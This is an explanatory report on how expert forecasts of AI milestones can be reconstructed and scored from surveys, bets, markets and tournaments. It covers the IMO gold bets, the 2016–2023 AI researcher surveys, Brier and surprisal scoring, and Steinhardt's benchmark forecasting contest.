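# What experts expected before AI milestones: reconstructing forecasts from surveys, publications and bets

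## What an ex-ante forecast is and how it is scored

According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), people have forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in the 1950s, where attendees answered a poll about the future. Forecasts have since accumulated in surveys, contests, markets, bets, interviews and research papers. These records are most useful after an AI system reaches a notable result, when people disagree about whether experts saw it coming. The best way to find out is to check what the experts put on record beforehand.

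One such disagreement arose in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the foremost mathematics contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the result "was obviously going to happen". Another wrote, "I don't believe anyone was forecasting this result". One reply cited a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, which had stood at about 40% before the announcement. The commenter who found the result obvious had bet on it at something like 20%. The commenter who thought nobody had forecast it clarified that many forecasts made no distinction between a program built around formal proofs and a general language model, and that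 the two called for different reactions.

The two were therefore partly talking about different events, and a price of 40% doesn't support either of them very well. Mowshowitz (2025) nonetheless cited market prices in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* as evidence that the result "was not expected".

The answer affects how far to trust the forecasts experts make today and how much a new result should change anyone's mind. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Within about a week, traders betting real money raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thought the original 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

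### Forecasts made before and explanations made after

An *ex-ante forecast* is a belief about an outcome that someone held, and ideally recorded, before anyone knew the outcome. This report covers forecasts of *milestones*, which are specified AI achievements whose arrival dates people can check, such as beating a Go champion. *Elicitation* means asking people for their beliefs in a fixed form, usually as probabilities or dates. *Resolution* means deciding whether the forecast event happened, using criteria written in advance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues hold that a forecasting target is usually valuable only if it is well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously.

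Criteria need careful wording. In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, discussed the chance that an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. They started from an existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky then noticed that its rules required developers to release the system as open source before the first day of the olympiad, so a private system could have the capability they were forecasting and the official answer would still be no. He restated his forecast to cover only technical capability, as Christiano (2022) records in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

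An ex-ante forecast differs from an explanation constructed after the result is known. After AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* presented a calculation based on work by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time. OpenAI's o3 model completed 20-minute tasks with 80% success. If that length doubled every three months, nine months of further progress, including the lag between a model's existence and its release, would raise it to 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes a contestant has for each problem. One reader objected to the word "predictable" and suggested "was predicted" if someone had made the forecast, or "should have been predicted" if the method had been available but people had misapplied it. Another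 reader ran a similar calculation from a different model's score on an American olympiad and found that it required two further doublings, when there was time for only about two thirds of one.

Either calculation would have looked reasonable in June. One of them now seems like the obvious choice only because we know the outcome. This is an example of *hindsight bias*, in which people who know an outcome tend to judge that it was more foreseeable than it was.

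### A probability, a median and a remark

Forecasts of milestones usually come as a probability by a fixed date, as a median arrival date, or as a remark of the kind "at least a decade away". Discussions of who was right often treat these as interchangeable. An invented example shows the trouble. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster gives these chances that some milestone will have arrived:

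| By the end of | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 85% |

The remaining 15% covers arrival after 2075 or never. A probability by a fixed date is a single entry in the table, such as 15% by the end of 2028. The median is the date at which the probability reaches 50%, here the end of 2035. A reader who has only one of these cannot work out the other. A colleague with the same 2035 median might be much surer about the timing and give only a 1% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. If the milestone then arrives in 2028, both medians are seven years too late, even though the forecaster in the table gave arrival by that date a 15% chance and the colleague gave it only 1%.

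Suppose instead that we have only a remark from the same day that the milestone is "at least a decade away". The speaker may mean that arrival after 2035 is slightly more likely than not. The median could then be any date after 2035, and the probability for 2028 could be almost anything below one half. Or the speaker may mean that 2035 is the earliest date worth considering, which leaves a probability of perhaps 2% for the whole decade. The forecaster in the table could nearly have made the same remark. Turning it into a number requires guessing how confident the speaker was, and anyone who guesses afterwards already knows the outcome.

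### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

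Because the gap is squared, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and states 20% can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Stating 0% instead, to sound decisive, worsens the expected score to 0.20.

*Surprisal* measures, in bits, how surprising an event is to someone who gave it probability *p*. It equals log₂(1/*p*). A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of one bit, and each halving of the probability adds one more. An event given a 20% probability has a surprisal of 2.3 bits.

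| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Surprisal if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 bit | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 2.3 bits | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 4.3 bits | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.6 bits | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 bits | 0.000001 |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so it is nearly the same for a forecaster who gave 1% to an event that happened as for one who gave 0.1%. Their surprisals differ by more than three bits, which makes surprisal more informative for milestones that people thought very unlikely.

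Christiano and Yudkowsky applied this arithmetic to their disagreement over whether an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%, so a gold would carry 3.6 bits of surprise for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky. Christiano wrote in advance that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if it happened. If it did not, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities of failure, 92% and 84%, were close. In such a pair, the more doubtful forecaster needs several failures to earn as much as the other earns from one success. AI did reach gold, and Christiano conceded.

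*Calibration* is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance, about twenty should occur. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without identifying which events are more likely than others. Suppose two of ten questions turn out yes. A forecaster who says 20% for all ten is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16, while one who says 90% for those two and 5% for the other eight gets a better score, 0.004.

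### How much one surprise can show

Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so one surprising result cannot show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. Events given a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time. A forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 10% has a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the events occur, and people will remember that one. Judging the forecaster by it is a case of *selection bias*, the distortion that arises because recorded or remembered forecasts are not a fair sample of what people believed. If an event given a 0.1% chance occurs, there is strong reason to doubt that particular forecast, but the forecaster's other forecasts remain untested.

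Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published before the 2025 olympiad, gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems. It gave only a 5% chance that one would either solve problem 3 or problem 6, normally the hardest problems, or produce a qualitatively creative solution. Language models from both OpenAI and Google solved problem 3, so the 5% forecast incurs a penalty of 4.3 bits under logarithmic scoring. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that problem 3 was unusually easy for its position. Five of the six problems rated 25 or below on the difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, which had happened only once before since 2000. The forecaster had misjudged the exam at least as much as the models, and he concluded that the medals revealed little beyond a gain in reliability.

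The argument is fair, but the person making it had already seen their own forecast turn out wrong, which is a reason to discount it a little. Someone made a similar argument after the Riemann proof, suggesting that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, an AI-risk researcher quoted in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), granted the point and replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected.

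The easy exam paper also shows why forecasts that share a cause are not independent tests. Gold for OpenAI, gold for Google and a solved problem 3 all came from the same five problems. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, and five or more occur. A well-calibrated forecaster would see that only about once in 600 tries, so it is reasonable to doubt the forecaster's calibration. But if all ten events depend on whether one new training method works, so that they happen together or not at all, a well-calibrated forecaster would see all ten occur one time in ten, and those ten misses would carry about as much information as one.

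This problem is severe in AI forecasting because a few technical advances drive progress on many milestones at once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Christiano made a similar complaint about his bet with Yudkowsky, and wanted a larger portfolio of bets. He had first suggested that someone who trusted the two men equally should afterwards give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if none did. He then backed away from those figures because neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

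### Four questions to put to any record

Before scoring a forecast it helps to establish who made it, when, about exactly what, and what being wrong would have cost.

It matters who made a forecast because "experts" covers several kinds of people. A *domain expert* is a forecaster chosen for knowledge of the subject, and a *superforecaster* is a generalist chosen for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Many recorded forecasts come from people in neither group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents to one survey as fairly junior, inclined to expect advanced AI soon, and worried about catastrophe. Knowledge of the subject also varies within a single company. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), called the IMO result "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI".

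The date of a forecast matters because opinions change. On Manifold, one trader reported pushing the probability of IMO gold by 2025 down from 58% to 40% in 2022. It later reached around 85%, then fell back to about 40% shortly before the announcement. Someone could therefore make the crowd look right or wrong by choosing which day to quote. A current figure can also include outdated answers. Mowshowitz notes that many participants on the forecasting site Metaculus do not keep their predictions up to date, so its published median lags behind what they would say if asked again.

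Small differences in wording can produce large differences in forecasts. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* wondered why its price was 70% when real-money markets were at 30%, until one suggested that the other markets probably required an open-source system. *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, a market with a million dollars of trading, accepted only two named competitions as evidence, and "Yes" sold there for a tenth of a cent on the dollar. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, whose title allowed until the end of 2025, Christiano had to specify that he would judge his own bet by systems built before 15 July. According to Sarma and colleagues, changing how a survey question about human-level AI is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

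People take a question more seriously when a wrong answer has consequences for them. A wrong prediction made to a reporter has few, and a laboratory can benefit from describing its own result as one that others thought was years away. A losing bet costs money, and the odds give an implied probability, the one at which the bet breaks even. But having to put up money can also discourage people from betting. The trader who sold IMO gold down to 40% thought the bet was a bargain but expected it to tie up the stake for years, and others with the same opinion may have stayed away for that reason. Christiano and Yudkowsky bet publicly under their own names, with only their reputations at stake.

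## Surveys of AI researchers

A survey sets in advance who will forecast, when, and about exactly what, but it does less to make respondents careful. Organisers publish pooled or anonymous answers, so respondents lose nothing by being wrong, and many may never have thought about a question before being asked it.

### Two polls about human-level machines

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists answered a poll about how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence "at adult human level". Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results. AI Impacts, a research project that collects and runs such surveys, notes in *Michie Survey* that his paper gives few details of the method and does not make clear whether he ran the poll himself.

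Respondents chose among five answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results as percentages: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. Those figures add up to 62, so they are probably counts of respondents rather than percentages. If so, 29% expected human-level machines within twenty years, by about 1992, and the median answer was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* cites that median as evidence against the belief that early researchers were all embarrassingly optimistic, but acknowledges that people who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but the poll had no test for "adult human level", so nobody can say whether the fifty-year answer came true.

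Müller and Bostrom polled researchers in 2012 and 2013. They coined the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it existing. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040.

That figure depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and heard from 170. Replies came from 65% of the people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that the two had organised or hosted in Oxford, 29% of the hundred most-cited AI authors, and 10% of the members of the Greek AI association. The Oxford attendees supplied 72 of the 170 answers and gave a median of 2040, while the most-cited authors and the Greek members both gave a median of 2050.

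### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her colleagues selected researchers by whether they had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted. Grace's team kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Many of the forecast dates for these have passed, so people can check those forecasts.

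Respondents given the fixed-probabilities form estimated how many years would pass before a milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The others, given the fixed-years form, estimated how likely the milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to, even if none chose to. This makes it hard to show that a task is not feasible, since a laboratory may be able to build a laundry-folding robot but have no interest in doing so.

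Each respondent supplied three points. To produce a forecast, analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. The choices have little effect on the headline result. From the 2016 answers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives 2061 as the year when the probability of HLMI reaches 50%, while a reanalysis in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives 2058.

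The way survey answers are summarized can decide whether a forecast for a single milestone looks right. The AI Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in July 2019. The median answer on the fixed-probabilities form was three years, or 2019, the correct year. Zhang and colleagues' combined curve reaches 50% in the middle of 2021, two years late.

### How far the wording moves the answers

People gave different answers to the two forms of the question, although both forms were about the same beliefs. When asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance, they gave a median of 40 years, but when asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, they gave a median of 30%. For writing a top-forty song, they put the 50% point at ten years under one form and gave a 27.5% chance within ten years under the other. If an AI had its first hit in the tenth year, the event would carry 1 bit of surprise by the first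 form and 1.9 bits by the second.

Grace concluded that people consistently forecast later dates when they are given years and asked for probabilities (fixed years) than when they are given probabilities and asked for years (fixed probabilities). Levermore (2023) compared ten of the milestones and found this effect in only five. Three showed no difference, and two showed the reverse. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the effect is large and has persisted. In 2023, respondents forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years when given fixed years, and within 17 years when given fixed probabilities.

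Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even greater effect. Besides HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so a world with HLMI should have reached this point or be close to it. Yet in the 2016 survey the forecast for all occupations was 2136, 75 years after the forecast for HLMI, and the gap has exceeded sixty years in every round for which Grace and colleagues report it. They do not know why, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs first may well lead people to give a later date.

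Alexander (2023) concludes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents made up their opinions on the spot. If so, the survey did not measure existing beliefs, and small differences between the forecast date of a milestone and the actual date mean little.

### Grading the 2016 forecasts

Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey's definition of "feasible" allowed laboratories a year to do the work, so he used what the experts had expected within five and a half years. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers and rounded each forecast down to the last stated probability, so a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as a 10% forecast. By his estimate, the experts expected about 9 milestones to have happened. He judged that 10 had, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15.

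He also computed a Brier score and compared it with the scores of altered forecasts. The last three rows of this table are calculated from his rulings.

| Forecasts for the 32 milestones | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' medians | 0.21 |
| The same, with every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both) |
| The same, with every wait shorter by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |
| The experts' dates, shuffled once at random among the milestones | 0.31 |
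| A random choice of 10%, 50% or 90% each time | 0.36 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 28% every time | 0.22 |

The experts' current score is 0.21, but some copies of the grading give the original score of 0.19, including *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) on the AI Impacts blog. Two days after publication, Levermore changed his grading of two milestones. He now counts beating the best StarCraft players as unmet and explaining an AI's moves in a game as met, so the number of milestones met stayed at ten. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. Explaining moves had a 10% forecast, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, that increase accounts for the whole rise from 0.19 to 0.21.

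One reader objected that random guessing would score 0.25, so the experts had done only slightly better than chance and the shifted forecasts had done worse. Levermore replied, and the reader accepted, that 0.25 is the score for saying 50% every time. Flipping a coin between 0% and 100% scores 0.5, and picking at random from the three probabilities on the form scores 0.36.

Levermore's arithmetic was right, but random guessing is easy to beat. The experts expected about 9 of the 32 milestones, or 28%, and giving 28% to every milestone would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Most of their measured success therefore came from predicting roughly how many milestones would be met, and very little from knowing which would come first. The average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, lower than the 0.31 from the single shuffle that Levermore took as slight evidence that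 they did know. His rounding seems not to have penalised the experts, though he suspected it had, since drawing straight lines between the stated points and reading off the value at five and a half years gives 0.22.

Alexander used a simpler method, comparing the year each milestone arrived with the experts' median year. He found that their forecasts were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". Only one milestone fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of. They had expected AI to have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

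#### Disputes over what had happened

Both gradings depend on debatable rulings. One milestone was to write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore ruled it unmet, and readers protested that teachers were already receiving suspiciously good essays. One reader had ChatGPT answer the survey's sample question, on how whaling affected the industrial revolution, and sent the essay to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore later thought that GPT-4, released in March 2023, did meet the standard, but he did not change his ruling. Alexander counted the milestone as met in 2023, exactly when the experts had expected it. Counting it as met under Levermore's method would worsen the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.24, because their forecast had been rounded to 10%.

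Assessments of the Atari milestone also differed. Zhang and colleagues counted it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark. Levermore and Alexander both ruled that AI had not yet beaten professional players at the full set of games. If both the essay and Atari milestones were counted as met, the experts' score would be 0.26, slightly worse than if they had forecast 50% every time.

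Alexander's tables are also inconsistent about two milestones, transcribing speech as well as a human and constructing a video from a new angle. The table for the 2016 survey marks both as met, but the table for the 2022 survey marks them as unmet. Both are among the six that arrived earlier than expected, so without them the balance becomes four to six.

#### Errors that cancelled

The total looks good partly because the experts made opposite mistakes in different fields. By Levermore's rulings, six milestones with forecasts rounded to 10% had happened: transcription, new-angle video, simple Python programs, two kinds of question answering, and explaining game moves. Four with forecasts of 50% had not: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes, and folding laundry. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* describes the same pattern, in which language and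 programming advanced faster than the experts expected and games and robotics more slowly. If Grace had listed fewer games and more writing tasks, the same researchers would have looked too pessimistic.

### Asking the same people again

Surveying new respondents cannot show whether individuals changed their minds, so in 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the earlier answers. For these 49 people, the combined 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a later attempt to track such changes by putting repeated questions to a standing group of forecasters.

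Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample from the same two conferences. They contacted 2,652 authors, heard from 524, and could use the forecasts of 296. They asked when each milestone would be *achieved and made public*, which is easier to check than feasibility. It is also a stricter condition, so an earlier date than in 2016 must reflect a real change of opinion. Dates moved earlier for 13 of the 18 comparable milestones. The date for an AI-written bestseller moved about 25 years earlier, from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier.

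Respondents could still fail to foresee a milestone that was only months away. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 group expected the Atari milestone in late 2033 and the 2019 group expected it in 2024. Zhang and colleagues judged that DeepMind reached it five or six months after the 2019 group answered.

Among the survey's new respondents, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's dates for milestones, such as laundry robots, and the same person's date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Accurate milestone forecasts are therefore only weak evidence that the same group's HLMI forecasts will be accurate.

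### The 2022 round

Grace repeated the survey between June and August 2022 with the same questions and definition of an expert. Of the roughly 740 people who answered, 45 had taken part in 2016. This selection from Alexander's tables shows the median forecasts from both rounds.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Met, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
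| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by June 2023 |

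The 2022 respondents predicted that the first three milestones were three to five years away, although all three had already happened. Grace had kept them in so that the two surveys would match. The respondents may have assumed that an old achievement on a list of future ones must mean something harder. To test this, Alexander looked at five milestones that were still in the future when the survey closed, and that ChatGPT met about three months later, according to his three judges. The respondents had expected these to take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

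Writing in June 2023, Alexander counted nine milestones that had come earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that had come later. No milestone could yet have been late, because every median in the 2022 round was 2024 or later. It is more informative that the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon, though these forecasting failures were not all separate, because ChatGPT alone met five of the milestones at once.

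To explain why the same kind of expert did well in 2016 and badly in 2022, Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, and that this number changes little with the date of the survey. An easy-sounding task gets three years, a middling one five to ten and a hard one about fifty. If respondents took no account of progress, their predicted dates should have moved six years later between the two surveys, and if they kept to their original dates, the dates should not have moved at all. The median shift was three years. On this account, the 2016 respondents did well partly because the middling tasks happened to take about the five to ten years that people usually give such tasks.

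### The rounds since ChatGPT

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues extended the survey to six publication venues and heard from 2,778 researchers.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. The wider sample does not explain the change, because respondents from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the others. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by only one year on average.

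Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, critics worry that people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. Grace and colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the subject in the invitation, and found no sign of a bias large enough to matter much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the sample. But it also means that most answers came from people with little practice at the question, and Grace and colleagues see signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters across the range of topics.

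In the newest round, from December 2024, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

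Those results also change how accurate the 2016 survey looks. When Levermore and Alexander graded it in 2023, the milestone of proving theorems fit for top journals counted in the experts' favour, since their median date was 2066 and it had not happened. The milestone also required the AI to come up with the theorems, so some might dispute whether AI has fully met it. But AI met the harder-sounding requirement, proving such theorems, about forty years before the median date, and the experts had given the milestone about a 10% chance of being met by then. The fixed-years respondents gave a probability for ten years ahead, and that date passed in mid-2026, so their half of the survey can now be graded too.

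### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Without a survey, people who want to know what a field expected usually ask someone who worked in it, but researchers can misjudge their colleagues' views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, found this among researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents gave their opinions on disputed questions and predicted how the others would answer. The predictions were often wrong. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought that larger models and more data could solve the field's practical problems, and they underestimated how many thought that insights from linguistics would be needed.

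Grace and colleagues note that only 327 of the 6,323 targeted researchers took part, so some of the mismatch may come from who replied. Even so, a researcher describing the field's mood in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, would probably have reported more confidence in scaling than most of these respondents had. People who now recall that "everyone" expected the language models, or that nobody did, are relying on the same kind of impression, and they already know the outcome.

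## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Like a survey, a forecasting tournament asks a group of people questions, but the organisers later score the answers and reward whoever did best. Scoring requires a named test, a deadline and a rule for which results count. The organisers usually also ask for a full probability distribution, so they can see how likely each forecaster thought the eventual outcome was, and they record the date of every answer.

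Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its organisers tracked everyone's accuracy, which let them identify people and methods that did much better than the baselines. Most of today's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one of those years. But the tournament's questions were geopolitical, and it wasn't obvious that skill in answering them would carry over to AI.

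### Paid forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. He asked them to predict the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on each of four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing systems. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, singles out two of these benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and a model has to produce the answer itself. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level.

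Both looked difficult. The best model solved about 7% of MATH when the dataset appeared in January 2021, and the paper introducing it reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew. The first deadline came less than a year after the forecasts were made.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
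| Recognising images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges, and progress on the altered images was slower than they expected. They had predicted a MATH score of 52% for 2025, and models reached about that score three years early. Steinhardt would have done worse than the forecasters on MATH. According to Planned Obsolescence, he found their prediction startling and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%.

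However, the size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. The record was set by Minerva, a Google language model, in a paper published on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%. If Google had waited until July, the question would have resolved at 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic, even though AI would have been just as good at mathematics. When scores on a benchmark rise in jumps, the error at a fixed date depends heavily on when one laboratory publishes.

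Steinhardt also considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, which he estimated at about $20 per forecaster per question, and Hypermind's form limited how wide a distribution people could enter. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one participant reports finishing 70th of 146 after missing badly on two questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026 on a form with no such limit. The group gave roughly a 75% chance that the 2026 record would be below the 50.3% that Minerva reached in 2022.

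AI researchers' expectations are harder to establish. Sarma and colleagues write that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in this contest, but in its first year it had no separate group of AI researchers to score. Steinhardt believed his colleagues would have done even worse than the forecasters, but he later explained that the expert forecasts he had in mind came from "informal hallway conversations".

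### The second year

On 17 July 2022, a little over two weeks after the first deadline, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, so he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4, at his 66th percentile. The 2021 forecasters had expected only 21% on MATH by June 2023.

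Both results fell near the middle of Steinhardt's forecast distributions, as a well-calibrated forecaster would hope, but two is a very small sample. He had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons, and on MATH he partly wasn't. Models already attempted each problem many times and gave their most common answer. He had hoped for gains from a better method than this majority vote, more mathematical training data and better prompts, and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The record rose by about 19. By his later estimate, 11 points came from a bigger, better-trained model trained on more data, and 8 came from training it on step-by-step solutions, while having less specialised mathematical data lowered the score by one point. He had thought a larger model might not appear at all and would add only a couple of points if it did.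 A method that improved on the majority vote did appear and added about 10 points, but it used training data that the rules excluded.

The Hypermind forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt and did worse. Their distribution for MATH included the result, but the MMLU score again fell far outside their distribution for that benchmark. In July their median for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%, and the forecasters had until 14 August to take this into account.

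A tournament may miss the people best placed to forecast a milestone in the last months before it becomes public, because some of them have promised to keep what they know secret. One participant in the Hypermind contest wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another reader replied that a prediction market should welcome inside information, and the participant answered that a promise of secrecy applies to betting too.

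Precise criteria didn't end arguments over resolution either. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs. One reader said the organisers had ruled out such tools early in 2022, because many contest problems become easy if a computer can try a thousand possible answers. Another couldn't find that rule in Metaculus's version of the question. The score that counted would differ by nearly fifteen points depending on whether tools were allowed.

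In 2021, forecasters expected models to score 52% on MATH by 2025, a forecast that seemed bold at the time. By 2025, models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of the benchmark.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared AI experts with generalists under the same rules, which Steinhardt's smaller contest could not do. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions covered the next two years, and others the risk of human extinction by 2100.

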